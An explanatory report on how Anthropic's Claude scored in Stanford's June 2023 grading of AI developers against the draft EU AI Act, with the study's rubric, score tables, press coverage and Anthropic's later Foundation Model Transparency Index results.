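# Anthropic's low score in Stanford's 2023 study of compliance with the draft EU AI Act

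## What the Stanford study graded, and against which law

In June 2023, four researchers at Stanford University graded ten AI developers against a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic, got 7 points out of 48. Only Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, did worse, with 5, as Axios reported in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

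The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the first draft in April 2021. A proposal then needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each settles its own position first, and then the two negotiate with the Commission present. According to the Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and sent the text back to committee for those negotiations. The first round took place that evening, according to a report on the vote by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

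The Stanford study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), came out the next day, so it measured companies against one institution's opening position. No company had a legal duty to follow that text in June 2023, and it never became law in that form.

### What the Parliament had added

The researchers chose this version because it was the first with duties written specifically for the developers of large, general models. The Council had touched on these "general purpose AI systems" in December 2022, but left a later implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, to specify how the rules for high-risk AI would apply to them, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2022). The Parliament put the duties into the Act itself. Daniel Zhang, one of the study's four authors, told Tech Brew that this was "the only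 version so far" with separate requirements of this kind (*Stanford*, 2023).

The Parliament called these models "foundation models", while the final Act speaks of "general-purpose AI models". The Parliament's text, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that this wording closely follows a definition Bommasani and other researchers proposed in 2021. The "provider" is the company or group that develops such a model and puts it on the market.

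Most of the new duties stood in Article 28b. Before release, a provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- train only on datasets under suitable governance measures, including checks for bias
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, safety and cybersecurity, among other qualities
- work to reduce energy use, and build in the means to measure it
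- write technical documentation for the companies that build products on the model
- run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. Annex VIII listed what providers had to enter in the database, including data sources, computing power and test results. The database was to be free and open to the public.

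The Parliament's draft applied these requirements equally to large and small providers and did not exempt free and open-source models, so the study could grade a volunteer-driven open project and a company like Google on the same scale. The draft also set fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover or 10 million euros.

### From 22 requirements to 12

The researchers looked for requirements by searching the draft for "foundation model" and related terms, following references from those passages to more general provisions, and then reading all 349 pages in order. They counted 22 requirements and dropped ten.

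The Stanford researchers left out ten of the draft Act's requirements. They thought five made little sense before the Act was in force: registration in the database, the pre-release compliance check, the quality management system, the safeguards against illegal content, and the "appropriate levels" of performance and safety. Two more, naming the provider and naming the model, were trivial because everybody knew the names. The duty to keep documentation available for ten years came too early, because foundation models had not existed for that long. The general principles for all AI were already covered by the requirements specific to foundation models. The duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI overlapped with the duty to disclose machine-generated content, so the researchers kept only the latter.

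What remained were 12 requirements that, in the authors' judgement, public information could settle. They sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Criterion | What it covers | Place in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | Where the training data came from | Annex VIII |
| Data | Data governance | How the provider checks its datasets for suitability and bias | Article 28b(2)(b) |
| Data | Copyrighted data | A summary of the copyrighted material used in training | Article 28b(4)(c) |
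| Compute | Compute | The model's size, and the computing power and time that training took | Annex VIII |
| Compute | Energy | The energy that training consumed, and steps to reduce it | Article 28b(2)(d) |
| Model | Capabilities and limitations | What the model can and cannot do | Annex VIII |
| Model | Risks and mitigations | Foreseeable risks, the measures against them, and why any remaining risks cannot be reduced | Annex VIII, Article 28b(2)(a) |
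| Model | Evaluations | Performance, including on public or industry benchmarks | Annex VIII, Article 28b(2)(c) |
| Model | Testing | Results of tests by the provider and by outsiders | Annex VIII, Article 28b(2)(c) |
| Deployment | Machine-generated content | Telling people that content comes from an AI | Recital 60g (in the preamble) |
| Deployment | Member states | The EU countries where the model is on the market | Annex VIII |
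| Deployment | Downstream documentation | The information that other companies need in order to build on the model lawfully | Article 28b(2)(e), recital 60g |

Companies could meet several of these requirements without publishing anything. Article 28b(2)(b) required providers to use only well-governed datasets. The energy article required them to make their consumption measurable and to reduce it, though the duty to reduce it would not have applied until the EU had published technical standards. Providers also had to give other companies documentation, but they did not have to make it public. The researchers had no access to the inside of any company, so they graded all 12 criteria on what the provider had made public. A low grade on data governance therefore means that outsiders could find little or nothing about how a company governed its data, which it may have done well or not at all.

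### How a disclosure became a grade

The draft set out duties in general terms. For example, it required a "sufficiently detailed summary" of copyrighted data but did not specify how much detail was sufficient. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric for awarding 0 to 4 points on each of 12 criteria, for a maximum of 48. All the criteria count equally, so a list of EU countries counts as much as a description of the model's risks.

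The rubrics come in two main types. The authors' *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* marks six criteria as "additive", which means that each specified piece of information earns a point regardless of the others. For compute, a provider earned:

- one point for the size of the model
- one point for the training time together with the number and type of chips
- one point for the total number of arithmetic operations in training, known as training FLOPs
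- one point for broader context, such as who supplied the computing power or how the provider counted the operations

Scores under a rubric like this leave little to argue about, because they depend on facts such as whether a provider has published the size of its model.

The rubric for copyrighted data leaves more to the grader's judgement. No description earned 0 points. A vague acknowledgement, such as one tied to the phrase "Internet data", earned 1. "Some grounded discussion" of specific copyrighted materials earned 2 or 3, and only a fine-grained separation of copyrighted from non-copyrighted data earned 4. The study did not further define the difference between a 2 and a 3. The rubrics for data governance, capabilities and limitations, and downstream documentation work in much the same way.

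Points mostly depended on whether a provider disclosed information, not on how favorable it was. On evaluations, for example, a provider earned one point each for measuring accuracy on several benchmarks, unintentional harms such as bias, intentional harms such as malicious use, and other factors such as robustness. A company that published a poor result for bias would have earned the same point as one with an excellent result.

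No provider earned full marks for risks and mitigations, because the fourth point required explaining why the remaining risks could not be reduced, and Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten did so. The highest total was 36, for BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project and the company Hugging Face. GPT-NeoX, from the open-source group EleutherAI, came second with 29, according to The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*. Bommasani and colleagues still thought the standard was achievable. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's grades on each criterion gives a total of 42, so most of the disclosures in question were already being made by at least one of the two providers.

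### Who graded, and how far they agreed

The study graded one flagship model from each of ten providers on 12 criteria, for a total of 120 grades. Greenberg's *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* lists the models as Claude, Luminous, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's LLaMA, Cohere's Command, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion v2, which makes images.

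The two lead authors, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, each assigned all 120 grades independently. They then compared the results with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by luck. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the graders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. Bommasani and Klyman reached 0.74. If both had used the five possible grades equally often, they would have agreed by chance on a fifth of the items, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they gave identical grades on about 95 of the 120 items (79%). If their grades had clustered at the low end, they would have agreed more often by chance, and the same kappa would mean a larger share of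 identical grades.

The authors called this agreement "substantial", which matches a common scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, where the word covers values from 0.61 to 0.80. The cut-offs are a convention. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the same scale, describes the categories as arbitrary. Kappa also measures only whether two people apply a rubric the same way, so two graders could agree perfectly while using a rubric that misreads the law.

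All four authors, including Zhang and Percy Liang, then merged the two sets of grades in a panel discussion. On the assumption above, the lead authors had differed on about 25 grades, or two to three per company, which makes small gaps in the ranking unreliable. A slightly different reading of one or two rubrics could have closed the two-point gap between Claude and Luminous, but not the 29-point gap between Claude and BLOOM.

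### The limits the authors set out

"Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?" acknowledges that its assessment was limited by its reliance on public information. It also says that its reading of the draft was "not genuine statutory interpretation", though it might help regulators where the text was unclear. Zhang made the same point to Tech Brew, adding that the draft lacked specifics on enforcement and evaluation metrics.

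*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, the study's public repository from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, states that "None of this analysis is legally binding". The researchers expected the final requirements, and the accepted interpretation of them, to differ from those used in the study. They also noted that providers would face other parts of the Act that the study did not grade, for example when somebody builds a foundation model into a high-risk system.

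The study's percentages need some care for the same reason. The study sometimes expressed totals as shares of full compliance, which puts Claude's 7 points at just under 15%. But a regulator would ask whether a provider had met each duty, and the draft had no category of partial compliance to match a grade of 1 or 2.

The 12 criteria leave out a few of the most substantive requirements, which the researchers said in a footnote they could not assess from outside because of the lack of transparency and established standards. They did not name these requirements there, but the most likely ones are "appropriate levels" of safety and cybersecurity and safeguards against illegal content. The scores therefore understate how hard it would have been to comply with all 22 requirements, and the researchers warned that low-scoring providers would have even more work to do than their totals suggested.

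The repository contains a written justification and a source for every grade. The researchers invited the companies to respond to their scores.

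## Where Claude lost its points

Claude scored zero on eight of the 12 criteria. Its 7 points were 3 for machine-generated content, 2 for member states, 1 for capabilities and limitations, and 1 for risks and mitigations. *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), on detecting AI-written text, and *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), on false statements by chatbots, later reprinted the study's chart of grades. The table compares Claude with BLOOM, the top scorer, and the five other closed language models, whose developers offer access but do not release the model itself.

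| Criterion | Claude | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Command | Jurassic-2 | Luminous | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Data governance | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Copyrighted data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Capabilities and limitations | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Risks and mitigations | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
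| Evaluations | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Testing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Machine-generated content | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Member states | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Downstream documentation | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **25** | **27** | **23** | **8** | **5** | **36** |

The other three models were GPT-NeoX with 29 points, Stable Diffusion v2 with 22 and LLaMA with 21.

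Luminous came last with 5 points out of 48. Techzine's *Research* lists the five criteria on which Luminous scored one point each, and they match the chart. The State of AI newsletter was wrong to say that Claude "was last with 7/48". The order of the bottom three models matters less than the gap above them. Luminous, Claude and Jurassic-2 are within three points of each other, and the next model, LLaMA, scored 13 points more than Jurassic-2.

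### What Anthropic had published by June 2023

Anthropic announced Claude on 14 March 2023 in the post *Introducing Claude* (2023). Much of the post is praise from business customers. Anthropic had published other material too, but this post shows fairly well why Claude scored low.

Claude got 0 on all five data and compute criteria. The post contains nothing about the text Anthropic trained Claude on, the model's size, or the chips and energy used. Its closest remark is that a second version, Claude Instant, is lighter, cheaper and faster. The *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* awards one point even for a description of data sources as vague as "Internet data", and one for a passing mention of data governance. Eight of the ten providers got 0 on copyrighted data, so that grade is less informative about Anthropic in particular.

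For capabilities and limitations, a "very generic/vague description" earned 1 point, and a provider needed specific examples or test results to reach 4. Anthropic listed summarization, search, writing, question answering and coding among Claude's uses and credited it with "a high degree of reliability and predictability", but named no limitations. A grade of 1 seems about right for that description.

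Claude earned one of four points on risks and mitigations. Three of the points were for listing risks, listing mitigations and describing how well the mitigations worked, and the chart does not show which of these Claude earned. No provider earned the fourth. The launch post included reports from early customers that Claude was "much less likely to produce harmful outputs", but no figures that would let a reader check this.

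Claude earned no points for evaluations or testing. The closest thing to a comparison in the post comes from the head of Juni Learning, an online tutoring company, who said the company had evaluated Anthropic against competitors before choosing Claude. Anthropic also wrote that it had tested its systems with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo during a closed trial, but it did not publish the results. The rubric gave points for internal tests only if the provider disclosed their results and process.

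The zero on testing is still a little puzzling. One of the four points was for outside stress-testing, and the rubric gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as an example. ARC's evaluations team later became the independent organization METR. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023) discusses ARC's evaluations of both GPT-4 and Claude, so it was public knowledge three months before the study that outsiders had tested Claude. The graders may have counted only what a provider published itself, or they may have missed the update. The extra point would have put Claude level with Jurassic-2.

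Claude's best score was 3 out of 4, on machine-generated content. A provider could earn up to 3 points for telling people, within its own products, that an AI had produced the text. The fourth point was for a method that still works once the text leaves those products, such as a watermark. None of the ten providers earned it, so none scored higher than Claude on this criterion.

On member states, a provider earned 2 points for stating which EU countries it allowed or excluded, and 4 for describing its practice country by country. Only PaLM 2 scored higher than Claude. A provider could earn these points without offering its model widely in Europe, since a list of excluded countries also counted. When Anthropic released the next version, Claude 2, in July 2023, it opened the chat service only to users in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases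 upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023).

The last zero, on downstream documentation, is the hardest to explain by Anthropic's business interests. Other companies were already building products on Claude. Quora offered it in its chat app Poe, Notion used it in a writing assistant, and the legal firm Robin AI used it to assess and redraft contract language. The draft Act's documentation duty was meant to help such customers. Google and Cohere got 4 points on this criterion and OpenAI got 3. Bommasani and colleagues called better documentation for downstream developers "low-hanging fruit", and noted that some providers scored worse than others that released their models in the same way.

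### Was a closed model bound to score badly?

One defense of Claude's score is that a company selling access to a closed model will not reveal how it made the model, so it automatically loses the points for data and compute. The study gives this some support, since Bommasani and colleagues found a "clear dichotomy" between open and closed releases. Open models did well on data and compute, where GPT-NeoX got 19 of 20 points, while closed models tended to do better on the three deployment criteria, where PaLM 2 got 11 of 12.

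According to the study, groups that release their models openly often value transparency anyway, so they also describe the data and computing power they used. A company whose model powers its main product may disclose less because it regards its mix of training data as a competitive advantage, or the copyrighted material in it as a legal liability. Companies that provide their models through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests to the model, do better on deployment because they can see and influence how customers use the model. Developers who let anyone download a model mostly cannot.

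But the grades of the other closed models show how little of Claude's deficit this explains. GPT-4 got 3 of the 20 points for data and compute and PaLM 2 got 5, so being closed cost them dearly too. They still finished with more than three times Claude's total. If one leaves out data and compute entirely, 28 points remain:

| Model | Data and compute (of 20) | Everything else (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
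| GPT-4 | 3 | 22 |
| PaLM 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Command | 7 | 16 |
| Jurassic-2 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude | 0 | 7 |
| Luminous | 1 | 4 |

Claude scored 20 points lower than PaLM 2 overall, and 15 of those points were lost in areas other than data and compute. On deployment, where closed models are supposed to do better than open ones, Claude scored 5 points, the same as the open GPT-NeoX and less than BLOOM's 7.

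Company size alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI and Google had far more staff to write reports, but Cohere, a start-up founded in 2019 that also sold access to a closed model, got 23 points.

### Documents and safety practice

A better defense is that the researchers graded documents about Claude, not the care Anthropic took in building it. Anthropic presented itself as a safety-focused company, and by June 2023 it had published a good deal of research, including 2022 papers on red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The launch post describes Claude as based on the company's research into "helpful, honest, and harmless" systems.

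Claude scored 0 on both evaluations and testing despite those papers, probably because they reported on research models. The study graded each provider's flagship product, and the papers did not show how the Claude on sale in June 2023 would have done on the same tests. A more generous grader might have given some credit, but even full marks on both criteria would have brought Claude only to 15, six points behind LLaMA.

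A model card, a public document on a model's purpose, training, limits and test results, would have been the obvious place to connect the research with the product. Anthropic seems not to have had one for Claude at the time. The launch post does not mention one. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, the company calls itself "a longstanding advocate for model cards", and the example it gives is the card for Claude 2, which came out after the study.

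Claude's score of 7 out of 48 therefore does not measure how safe it was. Kevin Klyman, one of the study's lead authors, told Axios that providers often fail to disclose how well their safety measures work, "meaning that we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". Poor disclosure can also hide how safe a model is. Claude may have been safer than models with three times its score, but outsiders had few published results to show it.

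One could instead try to measure the models' behavior directly. *Counter Turing Test CT^2* and *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* both praise the Stanford study but call it "inherently incomplete", because people must regrade the models by hand whenever they change. Each paper proposes its own index as the best measure for the risks criterion. One index ranks models by how easily software can detect their text, and the other by how prone they are to making things up. Either index would reveal something that a company's documents might not, but it wouldn't show whether a provider had described its risks and safety measures, which is what the Parliament's draft required.

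The distinction between practice and publication also has a limit as a defense. Claude missed 41 points in all. Twelve were for data governance, energy and downstream documentation, where a company could have met the draft's requirements without telling the public anything, and Anthropic may well have done so. But 28 were for information that the draft wanted in a public database or, in the case of copyright, in a published summary. For those, publication was the duty itself. Had the draft been in force, good work behind closed doors would not have satisfied it. (The one remaining point was for the watermark or similar method that nobody had.)

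### How cheap were the missing points?

Bommasani and colleagues thought that many providers could reach totals in the high 30s or 40s through "meaningful, but plausible, changes". Their main evidence was that taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's grades on each requirement gives a total of 42. They saw no significant barrier to better reporting on limitations, risks and standard benchmarks, and thought much of the work would take minimal effort compared with building and running a model.

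That figure is less persuasive for a company like Anthropic than it looks. Most of its data and compute points come from an open research project with no secrets to protect, and many of its other points come from a company that withheld nearly all of its data and compute information. The figure shows that each disclosure was possible for some developer, but not that one commercial developer could make all of them without losing something it cared about.

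A fairer test is to combine only the closed models. Taking the best grade that any of them got on each criterion gives 33 points. Of the 26 points that separate this from Claude's total, 18 lie outside data and compute:

- 4 for evaluations
- 4 for downstream documentation
- 3 for capabilities and limitations
- 3 for testing
- 2 for risks and mitigations
- 2 for member states

At least one of Anthropic's direct competitors had already made each of these disclosures, so it is hard to argue that they would have ruined a business. Some would have taken little more than writing down what Anthropic already knew, such as what Claude was bad at. Others, such as the results of tests for malicious use, would have been easy to disclose only if Anthropic had already run the tests. It seems to have had at least some results, since Claude 2, which had its own model card, came out on 11 July, less than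 four weeks after the study.

In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI justified withholding details of its data and compute by citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The Stanford study still argued that disclosure should be commercially feasible if providers "collectively take action" through industry standards or regulation. This implies that a company acting alone might put itself at a disadvantage that it would avoid if its rivals had to do the same. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on language models, did not expect large technology companies to disclose their training data any time soon. It also pointed out that all ten models were older than the draft, so the study could not show how hard compliance would be for a team that knew the rules before it started training.

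The same newsletter raised a problem with the points for evaluations. Developers often train their models on text that includes the public benchmarks, which inflates the results much as seeing the exam questions in advance would. A provider earned the accuracy point whether or not it had dealt with this problem. A company could therefore earn some of the points Claude lacked by reporting results that meant little.

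### The press coverage

On 22 June 2023, Axios reported that the study would feature in a hearing that day, at which the science committee of the US House of Representatives was due to question AI executives about developing the technology in the national interest. Axios took the EU Act to represent responsible AI standards, described leading models as "woefully non-compliant" with them, and named Anthropic and Aleph Alpha as the lowest scorers. DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act* (2023) singled out the same two companies that day. Tech Brew gave the totals for BLOOM, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA but did not mention Claude.

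The grades do not support the safety claim that some of the coverage drew from the gap between open and closed models. DailyAI, for example, wrote that proprietary models were "heavily tested and highly documented with robust risk mitigation strategies". Claude and Luminous, both proprietary, got 0 for testing and 0 for downstream documentation. A high grade for risks and mitigations meant that a company had described its measures, whether or not they were robust.

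In Europe, the study became part of a debate over whether the Act was too demanding. Around the same time, 150 signatories, including executives from Siemens, Renault and Heineken, warned in an open letter that the rules could make compliance prohibitively expensive, as the State of AI newsletter reported. Techzine presented the Stanford findings as evidence to the contrary. They are weak evidence about expense, because Bommasani and colleagues showed that many of the disclosures already existed somewhere in the industry but did not estimate what they would cost a company.

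## Anthropic's response and its later transparency scores

Anthropic does not seem to have responded publicly to its score, although the Stanford researchers had invited all ten companies to do so. The reports in Axios and Tech Brew include no comment from the company, and no later statement about the study has come to light. Anthropic may have answered the researchers privately, and its public silence is not evidence that it accepted or rejected the result.

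### The Claude 2 model card

In July 2023, a few weeks after the study, Anthropic released Claude 2 with a model card that included results on standard benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding, and on tests of bias and honesty. In the launch post, Anthropic advised against using Claude where physical or mental health is involved. It also reported that Claude 2 did twice as well as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-teaming test. Time reported that the training text came mostly from the internet, with some from licensed datasets or from workers.

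The Stanford researchers never graded Claude 2 with the June rubric, so its score can only be estimated. The table gives a strict and a generous reading for the three criteria that the new material affects most.

| Criterion | Claude, June 2023 | Claude 2, strict estimate | Claude 2, generous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Testing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Risks and mitigations | 1 | 2 | 3 |

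The benchmark results and the bias test would likely each have earned a point for evaluations. The point for intentional harms is doubtful. The red-teaming test measured how Claude 2 responded to harmful requests, but a few months later several of the same researchers found that no developer had evaluated multiple intentional harms. A generous grader might have accepted the honesty tests for the last point, on other factors. Anthropic later updated those tests in an appendix for Claude 2.1.

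Anthropic published a headline result and a rough description of its internal test, which is probably worth one point for testing. A second point depends on whether the graders would have counted the outside tests of an earlier Claude that METR had described in March.

On risks and mitigations, the card should have earned the points for listing risks and for listing measures against them. The third point was for describing how well those measures worked. "Twice as good as the last version" describes their overall effect, but not which measure made the difference or how often the model still failed.

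Even a vague description of the training text would also have earned a point on data sources, and the test results and stated limits would have added two or three points on capabilities and limitations. In total, Claude 2 would have scored between 14 and 19 points out of 48, at least double the original score but still below LLaMA's 21.

The timing does not show that the study caused the card. Anthropic probably ran some of the tests before the study came out, since it had to evaluate a new model before releasing it anyway. OpenAI and Google had already published evaluations of their flagship models. After the first card, Anthropic promised to publish one with every future model release.

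### October 2023: 36 out of 100

All four authors of the June study also worked on its successor. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Fortune (2023) called it "perhaps the most comprehensive attempt" so far to examine how transparent the leading language models were. The indicators fall into three groups:

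- 32 "upstream" indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power
- 33 "model" indicators on the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safety measures
- 35 "downstream" indicators on distribution, usage policies and effects on society

The Index measures how much a company tells the public, not whether the company complies with any law. The Index also covers more subjects than the Parliament's draft did.

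Anthropic, graded on Claude 2, got 36 points. The average was 37, and scores ranged from Amazon's 12 to Meta's 54. Anthropic ranked sixth of ten, much higher than in June. It was again weak on data and compute, earning none of the 10 points for data and none of the 7 for compute. It earned 4 of 5 points for capabilities, but only 2 of 7 for risks and 2 of 5 for mitigations.

Scores for three other companies are a rough check on whether the improvement was real or the questions were just easier, because the researchers graded each company on the same model both times.

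| Model | Share of the maximum, June 2023 | Share of the maximum, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 48% |
| PaLM 2 | 56% | 40% |
| Jurassic-2 | 17% | 25% |
| Claude (June), Claude 2 (October) | 15% | 36% |

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 scored lower on the Index than they had in June, so it was not generally easier. Jurassic-2 gained 8 percentage points, which suggests that the Index was somewhat easier for companies that had scored very low in June. Claude gained 21 points, so at least part of its rise probably reflects what Anthropic published with Claude 2.

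Anthropic responded this time. The researchers sent each of the ten companies its scores before publication and gave them two weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores.

### May 2024: 51 out of 100

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, came out seven months later. It kept the 100 indicators and the standard for awarding each point. In 2023 the researchers had searched the internet for information themselves, but this time they asked each developer to submit a report covering every indicator, and the reports could include information that had never been public.

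The researchers contacted 19 developers, and Anthropic was one of the 14 that agreed to take part. After the first round of scoring, the companies spent several weeks discussing the results with the researchers by email and video call, and could disclose more information to earn further points. Each company then approved its report for publication.

Anthropic got 51 points for Claude 3, 15 more than in 2023. But the average rose by 21 points to 58, so Anthropic went from one point below average to seven below. Anthropic also gained less than the 19-point average among the eight developers that took part in both editions, though more than OpenAI, which gained one point.

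Much of the general improvement came from the new procedure. Bommasani and colleagues found that the average developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which was worth 14.2 points. Without those disclosures, the average would have been about 44. The researchers count it as progress when companies make information public by answering a university's questionnaire, but this is weaker evidence that a company has changed what it publishes without being asked.

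### December 2025: 46 out of 100

In the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave Anthropic 46 points for Claude 4. (One passage of the paper has 43, but the published average only works out with 46.) The average fell to about 41. Only six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
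|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

Anthropic's five-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison, partly because the questions changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same. The researchers wrote 55 from scratch and derived the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a developer had previously earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for after the initial training stage.

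The source of the information also changed. Of the 23 developers the researchers contacted in 2025, only seven submitted reports, half as many as the year before, and Anthropic was not among them. The researchers considered it too important to leave out, so they prepared a report on it themselves, as they did for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched for public information by hand and with an AI agent they had built on Claude 4, then checked everything the agent found.

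This probably lowered Anthropic's score. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that a company can disclose things an outsider would never find. They also suggest that companies unwilling to write a report may be more secretive in general. As a check, they looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log or openly released model weights. The companies with their own reports still did better, but only by 4.6 points to 3.5.

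The researchers write that Anthropic's team "extensively engaged" with them after receiving its draft scores. These discussions could have made a large difference, since scores across the 13 companies rose by almost 10 points on average between the first draft and the final version. The researchers say they cannot tell whether Anthropic put more or less effort into transparency than the year before.

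Some of the decline looks real, however. In 2023, Anthropic earned three quarters of the points for explaining Claude 2's training methods. In 2025, it earned none for describing Claude 4's training stages and their objectives, and Wan and colleagues include Anthropic in an industry-wide decline on this subject.

Ranks within an edition are a safer guide than scores across editions, because all the companies in an edition faced the same questions. Among the six companies in the table, Anthropic ranked fourth in 2023, third in 2024 and second in 2025. Among all 13 companies in the 2025 edition, it ranked fourth, behind IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic and five other companies that year, and Anthropic scored more than twice as high as three of those five. Much of its rise in the rankings came from drops in other companies'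 scores. Meta's score fell 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's fell 14.

The three companies ranked above Anthropic sell mainly to other businesses, while Anthropic sells to both businesses and ordinary users. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have more reason than ordinary users to ask how its developer made it. Anthropic also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose five members in the Index ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but gain little from a very good one. The researchers have no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

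### Anthropic's reasons for withholding information

Anthropic earned 3 of the 34 upstream points for Claude 4 and 43 of the other 66. The pattern was similar in June 2023, when Claude got no points for data and compute, but Anthropic now does much better on everything else.

The 2025 edition also contains the closest thing on record to an argument from Anthropic against this kind of grading. For 27 of the 100 indicators, the company answered that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It added that disclosing its sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

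Those are separate claims. The second is a fair objection to reading the Index as a measure of responsibility, but the researchers also argue that outsiders need transparency to hold companies accountable and to put a model's test results in context. For instance, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests, so outsiders cannot tell how inflated the results are.

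The claim about competition is harder to judge, because Anthropic gave the same one-sentence reason for withholding very different kinds of information. Google withheld about as much, disclosing nothing publicly on 30 indicators, but it sometimes gave specific reasons that can be assessed individually. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing power and model size could help rivals reverse-engineer its approach. Anthropic did not explain in its answer why, for example, the mix of languages in its data would be valuable to a competitor.

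IBM earned all 34 upstream points, which shows that a company can publish this information and stay in business. But IBM is not a close comparison for Anthropic. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably took the most of it to train. A company that spends far more on a single model may have more to lose by describing how it did so. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies more open about many of the most opaque subjects, and they think government intervention is worth considering.

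### Tests of how the models behave

Claude has done better in tests of the model itself. In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI, which turns broad requirements of the final AI Act into technical benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus tied for first among the 12 language models they tested, scoring 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Claude 3 family had scored below average for transparency five months earlier.

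The two results are compatible because anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks on it, even if its developer has published nothing about the training data.

Claude Opus 4.7 also came first in LARA, another test of model behavior, in May 2026, with a score of about 54%. This score is not comparable with Claude's earlier 0.89, which came from a different test.

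## What Anthropic discloses now that the Act is enforced

Anthropic is now legally required to disclose information in the EU, but the final AI Act makes much less information public than the Parliament's draft would have. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI models when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most oblige a provider to give information to regulators or to the companies that build on its model. The only disclosure specific to these models that must be public is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

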